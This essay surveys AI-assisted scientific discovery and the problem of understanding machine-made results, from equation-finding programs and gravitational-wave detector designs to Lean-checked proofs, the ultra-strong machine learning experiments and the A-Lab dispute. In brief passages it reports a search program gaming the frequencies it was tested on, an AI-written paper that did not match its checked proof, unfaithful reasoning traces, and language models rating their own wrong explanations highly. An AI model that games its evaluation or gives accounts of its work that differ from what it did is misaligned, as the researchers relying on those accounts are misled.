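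Gürol Süel, a biophysicist then at the University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center, was in roughly this position. He worked with Lipson and Schmidt on data about several functions of a bacterial cell, and Eureqa found a short equation that also tended to hold in new experiments. The researchers could follow this hypothesis and had begun to check it, but nobody knew why it worked or what principle it might express. Schmidt compared the experience to consulting an oracle. He described the case in an interview without giving the equation or the number of new experiments, so it illustrates the problem but does not show how common it is.

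There may also have been less to explain than it seemed. To avoid Eureqa's inconsistency, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo wrote their own program, which selects the equation that compresses the data most, as a straight line compresses 1,000 points into a slope and a height. Even this program sometimes returned several equally good equations. They traced this to noise in the data. Above a certain level of noise, no method can identify the true equation. A biologist who asks why one of these equations holds may be trying to explain a fit that arose by chance. New experiments reduce this risk if they include conditions in which the rival equations make different predictions.

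The lack of an explanation may be temporary. Kepler published his third law in 1619, and Newton explained it by gravity in 1687. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo had a partial explanation much sooner. With the biophysicist Xavier Trepat, they gave their program measurements of cells in a crowded sheet. Within minutes it found that a cell's size multiplied by the pressure from its neighbours predicts when the cell will divide, ten times more accurately than size or any other single characteristic. Size times pressure has the units of energy, so the team could connect the result to physics they already knew, although a full explanation would also have to cover how a cell responds to that energy.

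### The end of insight

Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, thinks that cases like Süel's will become normal. In his 2006 essay "The End of Insight", which the science writer John Horgan quotes in his own *The End of Insight*, Strogatz observed that proofs increasingly depended on enormous computer calculations. Mathematicians could still establish what was true, but "we're less and less able to understand why". He expected the same to happen in physics, and later in biology and the social sciences. In 2011 he told Slate that people had enjoyed about 350 years of insight, starting with Newton, and were now reaching their limits. The open problems in economics, genetics and brain science involve interactions among billions of things, and people are bad at thinking about such large numbers.

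Muggleton made a similar argument in the same year as Strogatz's essay. Both arguments face the difficulty that a system with a vast number of parts can still obey a law that people understand. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but a short equation relates its pressure, volume and temperature, and physicists can explain that equation by molecules hitting the walls of the container. Strogatz may still be right about brains and economies, since they may not obey such laws, but the number of their parts isn't enough to show that he is.

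Lipson proposed that the machine should explain its own findings. People would first teach it some of their concepts, for instance by telling it that a certain quantity in the pendulum equation is energy. It would then have to describe each new finding using only the concepts it had learned. Lipson compared this to telling a child that an aeroplane has wings like a bird and an engine like a car. He accepted that the method has a limit, because a computer might eventually discover laws that people cannot understand, and explaining one of those would be "like trying to explain Shakespeare to a dog".

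Some of Lipson's later work shows how the method could fail well before that point. He and his colleagues trained a neural network to predict the next frames of a video, then reduced the number of variables it could use until its predictions failed. For a video of a flickering campfire, this showed them how many variables the network needed, but not what the variables were. "We don't have names for them," Lipson told Quanta Magazine. An explanation limited to familiar concepts cannot describe a variable that corresponds to none of them. But people can learn new concepts, as physicists once learned the concept of energy, whereas dogs can't learn to read Shakespeare. We don't know how far human learning can go. Strogatz wrote in 2018 that machines able to explain their reasoning could begin "a new era of insight", although he expected them to leave people behind in the end.

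### Gravitational-wave detectors designed by a program

Mario Krenn's work in physics shows what explaining a machine's result can involve. Violent events such as black hole collisions send out gravitational waves, which slightly stretch and squeeze space. LIGO, an American observatory, detects these waves by sending laser light down two perpendicular arms, each 4 km long. A passing wave changes the length of one arm relative to the other by less than the width of a proton, and the returning light reveals the difference.

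Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023), in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, looked for better detector layouts. They estimated that ten optical parts, such as mirrors and the beamsplitters that divide a ray of light, can form more than 100 million layouts, each with many possible settings. Nobody could test them one by one, so the physicists turned the choice of layout into a choice of settings. They defined a grid of cells, each with a beamsplitter surrounded by four mirrors, and let the program adjust every part. Making a mirror almost perfectly transparent effectively removes it, so with the right settings the same grid can represent very different detectors, including Voyager, a planned successor to the present LIGO design. A three-by-three grid has up to 187 settings.

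A simulator then calculated each detector's sensitivity at 100 different frequencies. When the physicists used fewer frequencies, the search program, Urania, produced useless designs that were highly sensitive at exactly the tested frequencies. Urania began with thousands of mostly random designs and ran 1,000 optimisations at a time. It returned more often to the better designs, made small random changes to avoid getting stuck, and removed parts that had no effect. The search took about 1.5 million hours of processor time.

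Krenn and colleagues first tuned more than 50 of Voyager's settings for each kind of signal, so that a design could outperform Voyager only by having a better layout. More than 50 designs did (the paper's counts vary between 50 and 59). The best one for studying the aftermath of neutron star mergers was on average 4.1 times as sensitive as the tuned Voyager. A detector with 4.1 times the range covers about 69 times the volume of space, so it should observe about 69 times as many events. These figures come from simulations that left out some sources of noise.

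The first designs made no sense to the physicists. Rana Adhikari, who had led the team that optimised LIGO, said in Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* that if his students had brought him such a thing, he would have called it ridiculous. To make sense of a design, the team made each mirror as transparent or as reflective as possible and kept the change if the sensitivity hardly fell. They removed or shortened the spaces between parts in a similar way and then optimised what was left. In the simpler layout they could look for components with a familiar job, such as a cavity, a pair of mirrors between which light bounces back and forth. They published explanations of three designs:

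| Target | What makes the design work | How the team tested the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| All-purpose | A 3 km cavity filters the light before it reaches the detector, much as in an earlier theoretical proposal, and sends a little of it back | They calculated how noise passes through the design, and found that without the returning light it is 1.4 times less sensitive at 30 Hz |
| Supernovae | Light pushes on 10-gram mirrors, which amplifies the signal about 1,000 times and adds little noise | They repeated the simulation with mirrors too heavy for light to move |
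| Neutron star mergers | A similar cavity with 10-gram mirrors, with one laser entering at an unusual place | They again simulated mirrors that light cannot move |

Adhikari's team worked for months to understand what the program had done with the long cavity. They realised that it was probably using a principle that Russian physicists had worked out decades before but nobody had tried in an experiment. They could then draw on an existing theory. Most of the designs they examined also shared an L-shaped layout in which two lasers enter through the arms, so understanding one design helped them understand others.

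Krenn and colleagues put all the winning designs in a public collection, the Gravitational Wave Detector Zoo, in the hope that other physicists would find new ideas in it. They had explained only three designs in detail, but they did not claim that the other 50 or so are beyond human understanding. Explaining a design takes much longer than having a computer produce more. For the neutron star detector, they explained a simpler layout that has half the sensitivity of the best one.

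Krenn's group had a similar experience with quantum optics. Two photons are entangled if they share a single quantum state, even when far apart. In 1993 Anton Zeilinger and his colleagues proposed a way to entangle photons that had never met. When Krenn's student Sören Arlt asked a program to find the best way to do this, the result looked nothing like Zeilinger's design, and Krenn was convinced it was wrong. The program had found a simpler arrangement that used ideas from another area, multiphoton interference. A separate mathematical analysis showed that the design should work, and a team in China reported in December 2024 that it did. Krenn told Scientific American that once his team understood an earlier design from the group, they could immediately generalise the solution.

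Krenn's programs search with simulators that contain only known physics, so an explanation of these designs in familiar terms must exist. Süel couldn't assume the same about his equation, which might reflect a mechanism that biologists haven't discovered. Even when scientists know the basic rules, the explanation can be hard to find. Another program derived a formula for the density of clumps of dark matter from a simulation whose rules physicists had written. The formula fits better than the one people had devised, but the physicist Kyle Cranmer says "it's lacking the story about how you get there."

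### Proofs that a computer has checked

In mathematics, you can be certain that a statement is true without knowing why. For example, if you cube any whole number and subtract the original number, the result always divides by 6. You can prove this by testing only the numbers from 0 to 5, because only the remainder when you divide the original number by 6 matters. The results are 0, 0, 6, 24, 60 and 120, which all divide by 6, but this doesn't explain why the rule holds. You can also prove it by rewriting *n*³ − *n* as (*n* − 1) × *n* × (*n* + 1). The three factors are consecutive numbers, so at least one is even and one is a multiple of 3, which is why their product divides by 6. This proof also suggests what to try next, such as multiplying four consecutive numbers, which always gives a multiple of 24.

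A computer can check either proof once a person or a program has written it as code in a language called Lean. A small program called the kernel confirms that every step follows from the basic axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that the kernel exists in several independently written versions, which are unlikely to share a bug. People can therefore trust a checked proof without reading it.

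On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased AI model. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, and the manuscripts form 372 groups of related results. About 300 of the results had Lean proofs, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research*. OpenAI warned that some of the others might contain errors. Soon afterwards, TheZvi (2026) noted in *New Math from OpenAI* that OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts, none of which had Lean proofs. Strogatz was impressed by the results, especially one on how fast a computer can multiply large tables of numbers.

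The results were hard to understand. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems among those solved. The colleague thought the paper so unintelligible that, had he been a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". OpenAI supplied summaries of the model's reasoning for only 10 of the 372 groups.

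A more extreme case followed on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had used its model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the pattern of the prime numbers. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean code, or roughly 250,000 pages according to Nautilus' *From Solving to “Digesting”* (2026). Reading it at 100 pages a day would take almost seven years. The day after the announcement, the non-profit that develops Lean said that it had run the checker and had "full confidence" in the proof. If the proof holds up, mathematicians had excellent grounds for believing the Riemann hypothesis within a day, but they may need years to find out why it is true.

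Even a successful check leaves something for people to do, because they must make sure that the code proves the statement they care about. They may also assume that a readable paper describes the proof that the computer checked. In September OpenAI had published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for flowing liquids, with both a paper and a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the two don't match, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports. Hansen thinks that the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says that its models may have found two different proofs. A mathematician who spent months mastering the paper would then understand an argument that the computer had never checked. (Unfaithful reasoning traces raise a related problem.)

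More than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, warned in an open letter that the companies' rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of the subject. András Juhász, a mathematician at Oxford, also wants to preserve people's ability to understand mathematics, but he sees no point in saving unsolved problems just to protect a familiar way of working (Proofs and Prompts, *AI and Mathematics*, 2026). Idrissi, in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026), likewise sees no good reason to let a machine prove a minor lemma but forbid it to prove the main theorem. He asks other models to look for mistakes in a promising argument and then reads it critically himself, which would be impossible with 17 million lines of code. A mathematician of 45 years, writing in Nautilus, thinks the profession will have to give less prestige to proofs and more to "digesting"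 them, which means working out why they succeed and where else the ideas apply.

### Does it matter if nobody can see how the machine did it?

The philosopher Paul Humphreys introduced the term *epistemic opacity*. As *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) summarises it, a process is opaque if a scientist cannot know everything that matters for deciding whether to accept its results. Anyone with a copy of a neural network can read all its numbers, but the network is still opaque in this sense because people can't tell from the numbers what rules it follows. The philosopher Kathleen Creel argues that scientists need more transparency than the numbers provide, because without it they can't explain why a model gives the answers it does and may mistake a quirk of the model for a fact about the world.

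Duede replies that this often does no harm. He relies on an old distinction between the context of discovery, in which scientists come up with an idea, and the context of justification, in which they show that it is true. If a chemist thinks of a molecule's structure in a dream, her colleagues test the structure without asking whether dreams are reliable. Duede argues that an opaque network can supply ideas for scientists to test in the same way, and gives two examples.

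The first concerns mathematical knots, which are closed loops in space. Mathematicians suspected a connection between a knot's geometry and an algebraic quantity called its signature. They trained a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements, and it was right about 78 per cent of the time, when guessing would have given 25 per cent. They then found which measurements contributed most to its success and used these to define a new quantity, the slope. Their first conjecture failed on some specially constructed knots, so they revised it to

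|2*σ*(*K*) − slope(*K*)| ≤ *c* vol(*K*) inj(*K*)⁻³

For a knot *K*, *σ* is the signature, vol and inj are two further geometric measurements, and *c* is a fixed number. The formula limits how much the slope can differ from twice the signature. The mathematicians proved this theorem without referring to the network.

Duede's other example is predicting where aftershocks occur after an earthquake. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, the best theory scored 0.583 and a neural network scored 0.85. Geophysicists compared the network's forecasts with known physical quantities and found three, including the largest change in shear stress, that accounted for almost all the variation in the forecasts. They used these quantities to improve the theory, which they could then defend on physical grounds without knowing whether the network had represented any of them.

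Duede argues that the knot researchers examined only the network's inputs, not its inner workings, when they worked out which measurements mattered. The inputs were never hidden, Duede adds, and the researchers could have found the same measurements more slowly by trying different combinations.

A more serious difficulty is that the way scientists discover a hypothesis can affect the strength of the evidence for it. A program that tries billions of equations will find some that fit by luck. If scientists then present the same data as evidence, readers need to know how many equations the program tried. Duede avoids this problem by requiring scientists to justify a result by a different method from the one that produced it. Guimerà and his colleagues only partly met this condition when they published their cell division result. They believed that no reviewer would accept an answer from an unpublished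 algorithm, so they tested hundreds of pairs of variables by hand, in an analysis designed to reach the program's answer, and reported that instead. Readers could check the result, but the paper misrepresented how the team had found it.

Süel's equation is a harder case for Duede than the aftershock theory. The new experiments were independent of the search, but they could show only that the equation kept predicting well, and Duede says this kind of support falls short of the standard in most sciences. The aftershock theory also had physical reasons behind it, but nobody knew of any for Süel's equation.

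The Riemann proof bears on the other half of Duede's view. He held that scientists usually need to see inside a network if its output is itself the finding, because nobody had established another basis for trusting that output beyond the network's past success. Mathematicians now have another basis in Lean, whose kernel can confirm a proof from any source, so they can trust the Riemann proof without knowing how Claude found it. Biologists have nothing comparable, because no program can confirm a claim about a cell from axioms.

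Duede's argument is about whether scientists are entitled to believe a result, so it mostly doesn't affect Creel's point about explanation. In both of his examples, people gained understanding by doing part of the work themselves. The mathematicians invented the slope and proved the theorem, and the geophysicists identified the stresses. When a machine takes the work as far as a finished proof, people have to gain that understanding by studying the result afterwards.

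## Experiments on whether people understand machine-made hypotheses

In 1988 Donald Michie, a pioneer of machine learning, proposed three standards for judging a program that learns from data. A program meets the *weak* standard if its predictions improve as it gets more data. It meets the *strong* standard if it also outputs what it has learned in symbols, such as logical rules. It meets the *ultra-strong* standard if it also teaches its hypothesis to people, who then do better at the task than they would have by studying the data alone.

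The neural network that forecasts aftershocks meets only the weak standard. Adam's statement that a certain gene encodes a certain enzyme is in symbols, as the strong standard requires. Researchers have to test people to find out whether a program meets the ultra-strong standard. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* recommends that builders of AI scientists make this standard a central aim, because it makes the quality of an explanation measurable. Muggleton, who had hoped in 2006 for hypotheses that people could understand, began testing people in this way ten years later.

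### How to measure comprehension

*Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) bases its measure of comprehension on the tests that children take at school. A child reads a passage and answers questions about it, including some whose answers the passage only implies. In the paper's version, a set of logical rules replaces the passage.

They define the comprehensibility of a hypothesis *P* to a population *S*, written *C*(*S*, *P*), as the average accuracy with which people in *S* can classify new cases after they have studied *P* briefly and can no longer see it.

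Michie's ultra-strong standard needs two more quantities. Let *E* be a set of examples and *M* a learning program, so that *M*(*E*) is the hypothesis the program learns from the examples. *C*(*S*, *E*) is the average accuracy of people who have studied only the examples, and *C*(*S*, *M*(*E*)) is the average accuracy of people who have studied the program's hypothesis. The program meets the standard if

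*C*(*S*, *M*(*E*)) > *C*(*S*, *E*)

and the difference is too large to put down to chance.

Suppose some people study the year's log for the houseplant that sheds its leaves next to the fruit bowl, and then predict correctly, for 60 per cent of new weeks, whether it will lose leaves. Others read the app's rule and are right for 90 per cent. The app has passed the test with these people, but it might fail with five-year-olds, which is why the definition includes *S*, the group of people tested.

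This mainly tests whether people can follow a hypothesis, and they can pass without being able to explain why it holds. A biologist who has Süel's equation for the bacterial cell, which Eureqa found, can probably predict new measurements better than one who has only seen the old ones, even without knowing why the equation works.

### Rules that people could use but not find

In the first trial, 78 students at the University of Osnabrück read definitions of four family relations and answered seven questions about each. They were studying cognitive science and had all taken a course in Prolog, the language the definitions were written in. The definitions didn't name the relations. One, for example, amounted to "*p* holds between X and Y if X is a parent of somebody who is a parent of Y." For some students, the researchers also replaced "father" and "mother" with meaningless symbols.

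Students who recognised this relation as "grandparent" answered 6.56 of the seven questions correctly on average, while those who gave a wrong name averaged 5.04. For "ancestor" the averages were 5.75 and 3.08. Recognising a relation may make the questions easier, or students who were better at the questions may also have been better at recognising relations.

Shorter definitions helped less than the researchers expected. ILP programs can shorten a hypothesis by inventing an intermediate concept. If a program first defines "parent", it needs three rules for "great-grandparent" instead of eight. The shorter version gave higher scores only in the hardest condition, and even that difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.09). The definition of "ancestor" was also short, but it refers to itself (an ancestor is a parent, or a parent of an ancestor). Only 32 of the 78 students named this relation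 correctly, and the students' scores were lowest on it. The number of symbols in a hypothesis is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to understand.

The second trial tested the ultra-strong standard with 43 students from the same university. The researchers disguised the grandparent relation as chemistry, replacing people with coded names and "grandparent" with "exothermic". The students received background facts and a few test results that showed whether certain pairs were exothermic. Metagol, an ILP program, had found the correct rules from the same results.

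The researchers asked 22 of the students to work out the rules. Thirteen wrote an answer. One was right, and the researchers left that student out of the scores. The other 21 then took the seven-question test and averaged 1.76. After reading Metagol's rules, they averaged 5.24 on an equivalent test. The remaining 21 students did an unrelated task instead, then read the rules and averaged 4.33. This was not significantly different from 5.24, so practice alone doesn't account for the improvement.

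The score of 1.76 is suspiciously low, because five of the questions asked whether a relation held, and random guessing would have got about 2.5 of them right. Some students probably skipped questions they could have guessed, so part of the later gain may come from students being more willing to answer. But the students also failed to write down the correct rules, which is consistent with their low scores.

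The trial supports an assumption behind Muggleton's case for machine-made hypotheses, that people can understand a hypothesis they could not have found. But the students had an advantage because they had known the grandparent relation since childhood, even if they didn't recognise it here. A robot scientist might propose a relation with no familiar counterpart, like the variables that Lipson's neural network found in the video of a campfire.

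### Explanations that leave people worse off

A machine's explanation can also do harm. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) used an ILP program to teach people a game. The researchers began with noughts and crosses, but three trials showed no consistent effect. Many of the adults already played well, and the explanations overwhelmed a group of schoolchildren. The researchers therefore invented the Island Game, which has nine territories on three islands. A player wins by taking a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The game is equivalent to noughts and crosses, but people are unlikely to notice.

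The ILP program learned separate rules for winning in one, two and three moves. Its rules use the concept of a pair, which the researchers had supplied. A player has a pair when she holds two places in a winning combination and the remaining place is empty.

The main analysis covered 58 people whom the researchers had recruited online. Half of them practised on example positions and saw which of two moves was correct. The other half also received explanations in words and pictures, which the researchers had based on the program's rules. These were the results:

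| Task | The program's rule | Effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Win in one move | Make a move that completes a winning combination | No significant effect |
| Win in two moves | Make a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent with none | Better than practice alone (*p* = 0.028) |
| Win in three moves | Make a move that gives you one pair; after your opponent blocks it, make the move for winning in two | Worse than practice alone (*p* = 0.005) |

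Ai and colleagues explain this pattern with what they call a cognitive window. An explanation has to satisfy two bounds to be helpful.

One bound limits the size of the rule. The researchers assume that people learn a rule by searching through the possible rules of that kind, and that they can only search so many. They estimate the number of possibilities as

*m*ⁿ × *p*⁽¹⁺ʲ⁾ⁿ

Here *n* is the number of clauses, or separate statements, in the rule. Each clause follows one of *m* templates, contains at most *j* conditions and uses *p* basic concepts. In the game *m* is 4, *p* is 2 and *j* is 2, so each extra clause multiplies the number of possible rules by 4 × 2³ = 32. There are about 1,000 possible rules with two clauses and about a million with four. The rule for winning in three moves has seven clauses when written out, and there are about 34 billion possible rules of that length.

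The other bound is that a rule helps only if applying it takes less mental work than solving the problem directly. The researchers estimate this work by counting the symbols a person has to keep in mind. They count 34 symbols for considering a single move, because the player must remember the board both before and after it. The concept of a pair saves effort because the player can look for pairs instead of imagining every possible continuation. The rule for winning in one move saves no effort, since anyone who knows how to play already looks for a winning move.

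A rule that saves no effort doesn't help people, but a rule that is too large can do harm. The researchers attribute the harm to people learning only part of the rule. For example, a player who remembers to make one pair but forgets the next step may have replaced a sound strategy of her own with an incomplete version of a better one.

The evidence for harm is thin because it comes from one rule and a few dozen people. A similar trial with students showed no significant effect, but its analysis included only nine participants. The researchers also estimated the size limit from how much of the strategy people in these trials could describe in writing. Participants recruited online seldom described more than two clauses, and students seldom more than four. The theory therefore fits the results it was based on, and testing whether the limit is correct requires a new experiment.

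If the finding carries over to research, a robot scientist's most accurate hypothesis will not always be the best one to give people, because they might predict better with a simpler hypothesis that is slightly less accurate.

### The order and wording of the lesson

One way to teach a rule that is too large is to break it into parts. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, tried this with merge sort, a method computers use to order a list by repeatedly merging short ordered lists into longer ones. Participants arranged pictures of fruit by weight, comparing two fruits at a time on a virtual balance. Some learned to merge two ordered rows before they learned to sort a jumbled one, and the others learned to sort first. Half of each group also saw explanations of merging drawn from an ILP program's rules.

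The researchers recruited 124 people online and analysed the 79 whose scores on a reasoning test were close to the average. Those who had learned merging first were significantly better at sorting. The explanations made no significant difference to the scores on either task.

The explanations may have influenced how people sorted. Among the 20 people who learned merging first with explanations, the number who used a method resembling quicksort, another efficient algorithm, rose from seven in training to 13 in the test. They got better results with this method than with their others. The group that learned merging first without explanations had to work out the lesson's method, merge sort, from examples, but came closest to it. The number in that group who used something like merge sort rose from two to nine.

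In these studies, experts wrote the templates that turned logical rules into readable text, but an AI scientist could write its own explanations in fluent prose. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) tested whether such explanations teach people anything. An ILP program learned a strategy for finding a fault in an electrical circuit, which was to choose the test that comes closest to splitting the possible faults in half. Several language models then translated the program's rules into plain English. The same principle underlies the information formula that King's group used to choose experiments, so the participants were learning a small part of what a robot scientist does.

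The researchers analysed the results of 144 people who looked for faults in circuits, blockages in water pipes and numbers in ordered lists. Forty had learned from practice alone, 62 had also read the language models' explanations, and 42 had read short explanations by experts. The three groups did not differ significantly on any task.

Among the 56 people who had done well on their first attempt, those given the expert explanations were better at diagnosing circuits than those who had only practised. The difference was about one standard deviation, which is large. The language models' explanations gave no such advantage. The researchers had registered the comparison of all three groups in advance, but they call this analysis of the 56 exploratory. They also divided the participants in several other ways, and each extra division made it more likely that some difference would appear by chance.

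Three language models had graded the explanations, and two of the three had also written some of them. They gave higher grades to the language models' explanations than to the experts' templates from earlier studies. Detailed, structured explanations scored higher, whereas the expert explanations in this trial were short and focused on how to make the decision. High grades did not guarantee accuracy, and for one part of the lesson the researchers had to reject several high-scoring explanations because they ignored the structure of the circuit. A developer who relies on one language model to judge whether another has explained a hypothesis well could easily choose an explanation that is wrong or teaches people nothing.

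### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's chess concepts

The participants in these trials were students or people recruited online, and the rules they learned were well known to experts. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment closer to discovery, in which the researchers looked for ideas in AlphaZero, a program that plays chess better than any human, and taught those ideas to four grandmasters.

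AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without studying human games. It combines a neural network, which evaluates positions, with a search through possible moves. It doesn't state its strategy in rules, so it doesn't meet Michie's strong standard, but researchers can read the numbers inside the network for any position. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a pattern in these numbers and searched for the simplest patterns that could account for a planned series of moves.

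They then discarded most of the patterns, keeping only concepts that were new and teachable. They tested whether a concept was new by comparing the network's numbers for AlphaZero's games with those for human games. To test whether it was teachable, they trained another program, which lacked the concept, on positions that illustrated it, and kept the concept if the program improved.

Each grandmaster first tried to find the best move in four positions for each of three or four concepts. He then saw the same positions with AlphaZero's move and the continuations it had calculated, but no explanation in words. Finally, he tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

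| Grandmaster | Correct before the lesson | Correct after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

The percentages are less precise than they look because each player saw so few positions. The first three players had 12 positions in each test. The fourth had 16, and he found one more move after the lesson than before it. Together, the four players found about 13 of 52 moves before the lesson and 24 of 52 after it. The study had no comparison group of grandmasters who took both tests without the lesson. The second set of positions may have been easier, and the researchers acknowledge that the difficulty varied.

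The players' comments are better evidence that they understood some of the ideas. In one position, a grandmaster developed his bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to a different square, where it tempted Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. White lost nothing by the detour, and it weakened the protection around Black's king, so that White could later give up the queen and still have the better position. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster called the move "clever" and explained what was wrong with the pawn's new position. He found none of AlphaZero's four moves for this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

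He could explain the move because it served aims that chess players already have, such as weakening the opponent's king. The researchers think many of AlphaZero's ideas combine familiar concepts in ways that go against the usual principles of human play. Krenn's group similarly found that an unfamiliar design for a gravitational-wave detector used known physics.

The lesson did not always work. For a concept about controlling more of the board with fewer pieces, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but missed the one in a later position. Some players mentioned AlphaZero's move in the final test and then chose another. The researchers suspect that these players had learned the idea but trusted their old habits more.

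The study suggests that experts can learn from a machine that states no hypothesis, but other people would find it hard to check what the experts have learned. A grandmaster who has studied four positions has to guess what they have in common, and another player might guess differently, whereas a biologist who reads a logical rule can see exactly what it means.

### From puzzles to a scientific hypothesis

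Research differs from these tasks in ways that could make understanding easier or harder. Scientists can take months over a hypothesis, as Adhikari's team did with the detector design that at first made no sense to them. Had they been tested after a few minutes, they would have seemed unable to understand it. Scientists also bring years of relevant knowledge, which the online participants lacked. But the rules in the ILP trials were short and correct, and the examples contained no errors, whereas a scientist may be working with a false hypothesis and misleading data.

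Tamaddoni-Nezhad describes an ILP program that produced hypotheses from a three-year British study of genetically modified crops that tolerate weedkiller. At each of 251 sites, researchers grew a conventional crop on one half of a field and a modified crop on the other. They collected more than two million insects and other invertebrates across the sites. Ecologists wanted to know which species ate which, because a change in one species can affect others through the food web, but observing every pair would have been far too expensive.

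From the counts, the program first labelled a species "up" if it was more than 1.5 times as common on the modified side as on the other, and "down" if it was less than about two-thirds as common. Biologists supplied background knowledge, including which species were predators and which were larger than others. The central rule was that species X goes up or down at a site if X is a predator, a smaller species Y has changed in the same direction there, and X eats Y. The program had data on the changes in abundance but not on which species ate which, so it used abduction, as Adam did, to find the "eats" statements that would best explain the changes.

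An ecologist can readily understand a statement such as "this beetle eats that spider" and immediately think of ways to check it, such as looking for the spider's DNA in the beetle's gut. The researchers searched the scientific literature by computer and found that other studies had already reported many of the feeding links the program had proposed. Links that the program gave a high probability tended to have several studies supporting them. The program also proposed some links that nobody had observed, and later experiments, including DNA analysis, confirmed some of these.

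Such confirmation is important because the central rule can lead to wrong conclusions. Two species may decline together because the weedkiller destroyed the plants that sheltered them both, even if neither eats the other. An ecologist can think of this alternative if she can read the hypothesis, but not if the program gives her only a forecast of each species' numbers.

Tamaddoni-Nezhad presents the project as an example of how ILP could meet the ultra-strong standard. The confirmed links show that some of the program's hypotheses were true, but the standard concerns what people can do with the hypotheses. To test whether the project meets it, researchers could give one group of ecologists the original counts and another group the food web, then ask both to predict which species would decline in fields they had not seen.

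The ecologists in such a trial might find the whole web much harder to use than a single link. A later study used the webs to test whether modified crops made farmland ecosystems more fragile. The webs from the two halves of the fields were very similar in structure, although the original analysis had found significant changes in some individual species. The researchers had to simulate the loss of species to find that the webs also responded to it in similar ways.

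## Whether researchers can catch errors by reading the record

An ecologist can test a proposed link in a food web directly, but many results cost too much to test again, so people have to rely on the research record. The reply to Muggleton's warning depends on the assumption that trained researchers who read the record will find the errors that matter. In a well-known dispute about a robot scientist, outside chemists found serious errors in less than six weeks, but they also needed knowledge of chemistry that the record didn't contain.

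### A-Lab and its 41 new compounds

A-Lab is a robot scientist at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California that makes inorganic powders. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (*Nature*, 29 November 2023), Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues originally reported that A-Lab had made 41 novel compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

A-Lab starts with a target compound that calculations predict to be stable. A program trained on published recipes proposes up to five sets of ingredients, and another program proposes a temperature. Robot arms mix the powders, heat them in a furnace and carry the product to an X-ray machine. If the target makes up less than half of the product, A-Lab uses the reactions it has observed to choose better ingredients. Each hypothesis is that a certain recipe yields a certain compound, so A-Lab's hypotheses are as easy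 to follow as Adam's.

Identifying what came out of the furnace is harder. X-rays bounce off a crystal at angles that depend on the arrangement of its atoms, producing a pattern of peaks. A mixture of compounds produces several overlapping patterns. Chemists separate them by Rietveld refinement, adjusting a model of the crystals until the predicted pattern fits the measured one. A-Lab left both the identification of the compounds and the refinement to software.

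Forty days after the paper came out, chemists at Princeton University and University College London posted a preprint, *Challenges in high-throughput inorganic material prediction and autonomous synthesis* (2024). The final version, by Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), appeared in *PRX Energy* that March under almost the same title. The preprint identified four common shortfalls in A-Lab's analysis and, as Chemistry in Australia reported, concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials at all. (It refers to 43 materials, presumably because the A-Lab team had made two more by regrinding and reheating failed samples by hand.)

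One of the critics' objections was that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably disordered compounds that chemists already knew. Suppose a compound contains equal numbers of atoms of two similar metals. In an ordered crystal, each metal has its own positions, like the black and white squares of a chessboard. In a disordered one, the two metals share the positions at random. Ordered crystals are much easier to calculate, so the database that supplied A-Lab's targets represents every compound as ordered. According to the critics, A-Lab had predicted ordered versions of the known compounds and counted these as new. Robert Palgrave, one of the critics, also told Chemistry World that he saw problems in the automated refinement.

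The critics used A-Lab's record to compare the diffraction data with the software's interpretation, and the predicted compounds with those that chemists had already reported. Neither comparison required knowing how A-Lab chose its recipes. The raw measurements were more useful than the machine's conclusions, because readers could not have tested the conclusions without them.

The disorder problem would be easy to miss even in a perfect log, because no step had failed. The software compared each sample with the structures it had, as its builders intended. To see the mistake, a reader had to know that certain metals tend to share positions and that somebody had already described the result. King's group similarly found Adam's probable mistake about the gene BCY1 by reading other researchers' papers.

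### What the correction settled

Gerbrand Ceder, one of A-Lab's builders, replied on LinkedIn that he had "no doubt that a human can perform a higher-quality refinement on these samples". According to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*, he thanked Palgrave for his feedback on "the data we shared" and said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve.

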